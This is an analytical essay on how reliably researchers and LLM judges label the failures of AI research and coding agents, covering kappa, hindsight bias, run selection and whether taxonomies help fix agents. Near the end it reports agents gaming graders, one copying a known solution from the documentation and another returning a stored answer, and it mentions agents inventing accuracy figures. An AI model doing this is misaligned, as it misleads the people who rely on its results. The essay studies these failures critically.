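Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, so Barke and colleagues calculated it for each pair (0.93, 0.87 and 0.9) and took the mean. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 runs. Based on how common each category was in their data, chance agreement was about 18%, so a kappa of 0.89 means a pair disagreed on about three runs. One more disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.04, and a rough 95% confidence interval is 0.76 to 1.

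The 0.398 in *The Collaboration Tax* is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers. It covers only one dimension of the analysis, but it shows that experts don't always reach 0.8 or more. The figures elsewhere may be high partly because a team that gets a low kappa can keep revising its categories until the number rises.

### Agreement after revision

Fei and colleagues revised their categories in this way. By the fifth round, their experts had already compared labels on the same 50 runs four times and could remember what they had decided. Their kappa of 0.85 shows that people who have worked through these cases together can agree on them, but it is weaker evidence that the labels on the other 750 runs are reliable. A fairer test would use fixed definitions and runs the experts had never seen.

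Barke and colleagues came closer to this when they labelled 45 runs from other datasets with their frozen categories, to see whether the taxonomy still fitted. But they measured agreement on 30 runs from the three sources they had used to build the taxonomy.

Fei and colleagues used the same 50 runs to test their LLM judge. The judge's prompt contains nine rules drawn from earlier rounds of annotation, so the runs may not have been new cases for it either. An LLM also helped decide whether the judge's findings matched the experts'. About 15% of the judge's labels weren't among the experts' labels, and the judge missed about 19% of the labels the experts had given.

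With the judge's accuracy of 92.1%, these error rates give an estimate of how many failures the experts found. If q is the share of all run-and-pattern pairs that the experts marked, the judge's misses and false alarms add up to

q(1 − 0.807) + 0.807q(1/0.854 − 1) = 1 − 0.921,

so q is about 0.24. That is about 11 of the 45 patterns per run for the experts, and by the same figures about 10 for the judge. But in the full collection the judge marked about 16 per run. The 50 runs may have had unusually few failures, or the judge may have marked failures more freely in the full collection, in which case its labels there could match the experts' less well than 0.75 suggests. The estimate assumes that the published figures pool all patterns and runs. That may not be quite right, since they would then imply a kappa of 0.78.

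By the same estimate, a judge that never found any failure would be about 76% accurate. The simpler judge, which read only the transcript, was 84.6% accurate, about nine points better, and its kappa was only 0.53.

### Why judgement is harder to label

Fei and colleagues are less confident in the patterns they classify under cognitive depth, such as not questioning a result or not changing a failing plan. It is easier to agree that a code file contradicts a report than that an agent should have thought harder. This group includes the most common pattern, finding a serious flaw and not correcting it. It is easy to check whether the agent wrote down a flaw and left the report unchanged, but whether the flaw was serious is a matter of judgement.

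In one case, an agent had to recover physical parameters from data in six sub-problems, and its score was its average improvement over a reference method. It beat the reference on four, but a score of −12.1 on another lowered the average to −2.03. The agent recognised this and tried that sub-problem again, then concluded that too little data limited its result. It spent its remaining effort on a sub-problem where it already beat the reference, which raised the average by only 0.07, whereas halving the −12.1 deficit would have raised it by about 1.

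Fei and colleagues call this misallocated effort, which is fair only if the bad sub-problem could still improve. It had already improved from −56.5 to −12.1, which favours their reading, but the agent may have been right that it had reached the limit. This can't be settled from the files without further work on the sub-problem. They also give the run the code they use elsewhere for missing baselines, which fits poorly because the agent compared itself with a reference throughout.

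### Judges that agree with themselves

The highest kappa in the table, 0.928, is the weakest evidence that the labels are right. Trinh and colleagues ran an LLM judge, Sonnet 4, more than once, and this kappa measures how well its labels agreed across runs. A judge that always mistook planning failures for coding failures could still score a perfect 1. People checked the judge only by reviewing random subsets of its labels, and they revised its instructions until they saw no systematic disagreements. Trinh and colleagues report no kappa between the judge and people.

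They did compare a different judge with human annotators, and found that it had 97% precision and 91% recall. But that judge decides whether an agent's question asks for one of the missing pieces of information. Like PaperBench's grading judge, it doesn't assign failure categories.

Labels can also differ between judge models, even when one model labels consistently. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three more judge models the same answers and failure definitions, and their labels differed on the finer categories.

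*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that reads an agent's runs, writes a list of failure categories for that agent, and accepts the list only if LLM annotators agree when they use it. Four annotators label five new runs, discuss them and calculate kappa. The system accepts the taxonomy if kappa reaches 0.75 and the categories cover enough of the failures. Otherwise it revises the categories and tries again, for up to five rounds in total.

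Five runs is a very small sample, and a taxonomy gets several chances to pass. If a poor one had a 30% chance of passing each round by luck, it would pass at least one of five rounds about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that this test shows only that annotators can apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct. To check correctness, they compared their LLM panel's labels with those that four software-engineering experts had given 117 runs in an earlier project. The panel reached a kappa of 0.725 with the experts on broad areas of failure. In a simplified comparison, a panel of different models reached 0.682, while four copies of one model reached 0.625, perhaps because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

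### Knowing how the run ended

Human labellers can also agree with each other and be wrong. They usually know that a run failed before they look for the reason, which makes it tempting to see an early step as the decisive error. Zhao and colleagues identified each decisive error with the whole run in view. They also found that in 71% of successful runs, agents made at least one error and recovered from it. An unchecked assumption at step 7 might therefore be labelled the decisive error in one run and a harmless slip in another, depending on what happened later.

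Zhao and colleagues also tested how well a reader could judge a run without knowing how it ended. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of each run and asked whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. Its "yes" answers were right 82% of the time, but it caught few of the runs that had passed that point. It caught at most 28.8%, when it had the task's requirements, and 18.2% when it had only the task's name. Part of the gap may be due to the model, since people might notice more, but these failures are still much harder to see as they happen than afterwards.

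Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two annotators then reviewed the run and decided on the labels separately. If both started from the same draft, they may have agreed more often than if they had started from nothing, particularly on close calls. This could have raised the kappa of 0.83 for root causes and the figures of at least 0.94 for the timing of the errors.

Agreement within a team is also weak evidence that another team would choose the same labels. Barke and colleagues reread a run from Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs in which annotators had marked the step that caused each failure. In this run, the annotators had marked a step that the agents recovered from by switching from a web-browsing agent to one that reads files. Barke and colleagues chose a later step, where an agent made up a file path. The two teams could disagree in this way even if each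 had a high kappa among its own annotators.

A checklist can make the problem worse by giving labellers more failures to look for. Cemri and colleagues asked two language models to predict whether runs had succeeded. The predictions became 13 to 24 percentage points less accurate when the models had to go through every failure category before deciding, because they then predicted failure even for successful runs. This is a worry for AutoResearchEval, whose judge also had to find a minimum number of problems in every run.

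### Labelling one's own agent

Huang and colleagues labelled the failures of an agent they had built, as did Trehan and Chopra. Builders know their scaffold well, so they are more likely to recognise a failure it caused. But once they have fixed the faults they know about, they may be too quick to blame the model for the remaining failures. Colleagues who built the scaffold together will probably share any such bias, and their agreement will raise kappa even where the labels are wrong.

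Outsiders don't necessarily label failures more reliably than an agent's builders do. Wu and colleagues, who did not build the MLAgentBench agent, read its traces and blamed the model for ignoring instructions in one run, although a misleading error message from the scaffold had probably contributed. Ideally, builders and outsiders would label the same runs separately, and their disagreements would show which labels depend on who is reading.

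### Which runs get read

Accurate labels can still mislead if the runs are unrepresentative. Zhao and colleagues had 3,843 completed runs on 240 tasks. To compare 21 combinations of model and scaffold fairly, they kept only 1,794, from the 89 tasks with a nearly complete set of runs. They also left out runs that timed out or were incomplete. They acknowledge that this may introduce bias, and it means their figures can't show how often timeouts cause failure.

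Any overall percentage also depends on how many runs come from each source. Barke and colleagues found that a user's unclear request was the main problem in 33% of failed runs on retail customer service, but in none of those by Magentic-One, a system that works with websites and files. Safety policies or access restrictions blocked the agents in 20.5% of the Magentic-One failures and in none of the retail ones.

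Misreading a tool's output was the most common category in their collection, at about 31% of the 170 runs. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a very similar label was so rare that it was among the last to appear as the sample grew. The two collections come from different systems and their definitions may differ, but a reader's idea of how much this failure matters would depend heavily on which one they had read.

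### Hard tasks and long runs

A failure category may also be common in failed runs only because both the category and failure are more common on hard tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were longer than their successful ones. On one benchmark, two of its agents took about 20 more steps when they failed, and a third took 49 more. Harder tasks may explain both the extra steps and the failures, so the difference in length doesn't by itself show that long, wandering runs cause failure.

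Zhao and colleagues cite a later study that found the opposite once it took difficulty into account. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 software bugs. When they compared each agent's failed runs with its own successful ones, they controlled for the agent but not for the task, since agents fail more often on hard bugs. They then compared agents that failed on a bug with agents that fixed the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't. For each bug, they calculated

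Δ = average length of failed runs − average length of successful runs.

The link between length and failure reversed, so on the same bug the failed runs tended to be shorter.

Both results can be true at once. In this invented example, failed runs are shorter than successful ones on each task but almost twice as long overall:

| Task | Successful runs | Average steps | Failed runs | Average steps |
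|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Hard | 10 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 24 | 100 | 46.5 |

The reversal doesn't prove that longer runs help, because a comparison within one task is between different agents, and the better agents may take more steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção call length an ambiguous signal for this reason. On one bug with a one-line fix, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 took 37 and 36 steps in the same scaffold. Claude made a single edit and tested it several times, while GPT-4 made many edits, 28 with syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. How agents used their steps was a more consistent guide to success than how many they took. Agents that read more of the code before editing and tested more of their work succeeded more often.

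Human ratings of difficulty are a poor substitute for comparing runs on the same task. All 19 agents failed on 12 bugs that needed only small changes and that people had expected to take an hour at most.

In research agents, the labels "stuck in debugging" and "kept retrying the first approach" both describe what long runs on hard tasks look like. An agent might loop because the task is beyond it, in which case stopping the loop wouldn't save the run. The best comparison is between successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task, which controls for differences between agents and between tasks. Cemri and colleagues made this comparison on 17 command-line tasks, using five attempts at each by one agent, some successful and some not. Failed attempts had a median of four failure labels, and successful ones had three. Picking the attempt with the fewest labels would find a successful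 one 67% of the time, compared with 58% for a random pick. That gain is only about one and a half tasks out of 17, so the labels carried little information about success.

Chan and colleagues ran each of their agents at least three times on every MLE-bench competition, so a similar comparison would be possible there.

### What reading the runs can find

Despite these problems, reading runs can reveal failures that don't show in the score. In one AutoResearchEval task, an agent had to learn from examples how to solve a differential equation. The task's documentation mentioned the exact solution, sin(πx), so the agent submitted that formula without ever reading the training data. Its error was close to zero, which would make this one of the best runs in the collection if runs were judged by error alone.

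Another agent had to search for the best design for a quantum error-correcting code. Its program included a real search, but ran it only under a setting that the grader never used. By default, the program returned a stored answer.

Readers can check these descriptions against the code, so the descriptions don't depend on how often two experts agree. Many hallucinated results can also be checked directly. If an agent reports 74% accuracy, readers can check whether any run printed that number. Fei and colleagues require their judge to support every problem it reports with evidence such as a log line, a file name or an exact value, so readers can check at least part of each label.

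But checking the facts doesn't always settle which label applies. The quantum agent openly described its shortcut in the program's documentation, and the stored answer had probably come from a real search in an earlier session. Fei and colleagues consider the run invalid because the program produced its answer without doing the work the task required. Someone else might accept the answer and object only to the missing computation.

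### Judging categories by the repairs they suggest

Cemri and colleagues sort failures by how a developer would fix them: by changing the scaffold, changing the role of a particular agent (such as one that checks another's work), or supplying missing knowledge about the task. They argue that there is no true taxonomy to discover, so a category is good if it helps someone improve the agent.

In the earlier example, an agent plans too large a network, can't fix its evaluation code, runs out of time and invents an accuracy figure. Labellers may never agree on what caused the failure, but a developer can use their labels without that agreement. Each label suggests a change, such as estimating the training time first, testing the evaluation code before training, or comparing reported numbers with the logs. The developer can try all of these and keep the ones that work. Used this way, labelling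 is close to the experiments that remove a suspected cause.

Cemri and colleagues tested whether AdaMAST's categories led to better agents. In one experiment, a program repeatedly rewrote an agent system, guided by either a free-form critique of its failures or a diagnosis using the categories. The system scored 3.5 to 7.5 points higher with the categories than with free-form critiques on all five benchmarks. On the largest, a set of 655 olympiad problems, the final system solved 91.9% with AdaMAST's categories, 89.5% with MAST's fixed list and 87.9% with free-form critiques.

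In another experiment, GPT-5 fixed 25 of 50 software bugs without stopping to check its work. When it stopped at set points to check, it fixed 30 with free-form reflection, 34 with MAST's list of failures and 35 with a list written for that agent. Having a list may have helped, but the tailored list was only one bug ahead of MAST's. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in another scaffold, the tailored list led by five runs out of 150. These results are stronger evidence that a list of failures is useful than that it needs to be tailored to each agent.

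Cemri and colleagues also compared the taxonomies AdaMAST wrote for six kinds of task. On average, two taxonomies shared only 14% of the categories that appeared in either. The overlap rose to 50% when they compared broad kinds of failure, such as looping or running out of context, so some of the difference may come from how finely AdaMAST divided the failures and what it called them.

An individual label can be right or wrong even if there is no true taxonomy. The argument that there is none is convincing for the choice of categories, since nothing in a run determines whether a crash and a wrong formula belong together. But once a team has defined a hallucinated result as one that no run produced, the files determine whether a given run contains one.

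Judging failure categories only by how much fixing them raises an agent's score can also make important ones look useless. On MLE-bench, stopping an agent from inventing results in its notes might not win it any extra medals, but it would matter to anyone who relied on those notes.
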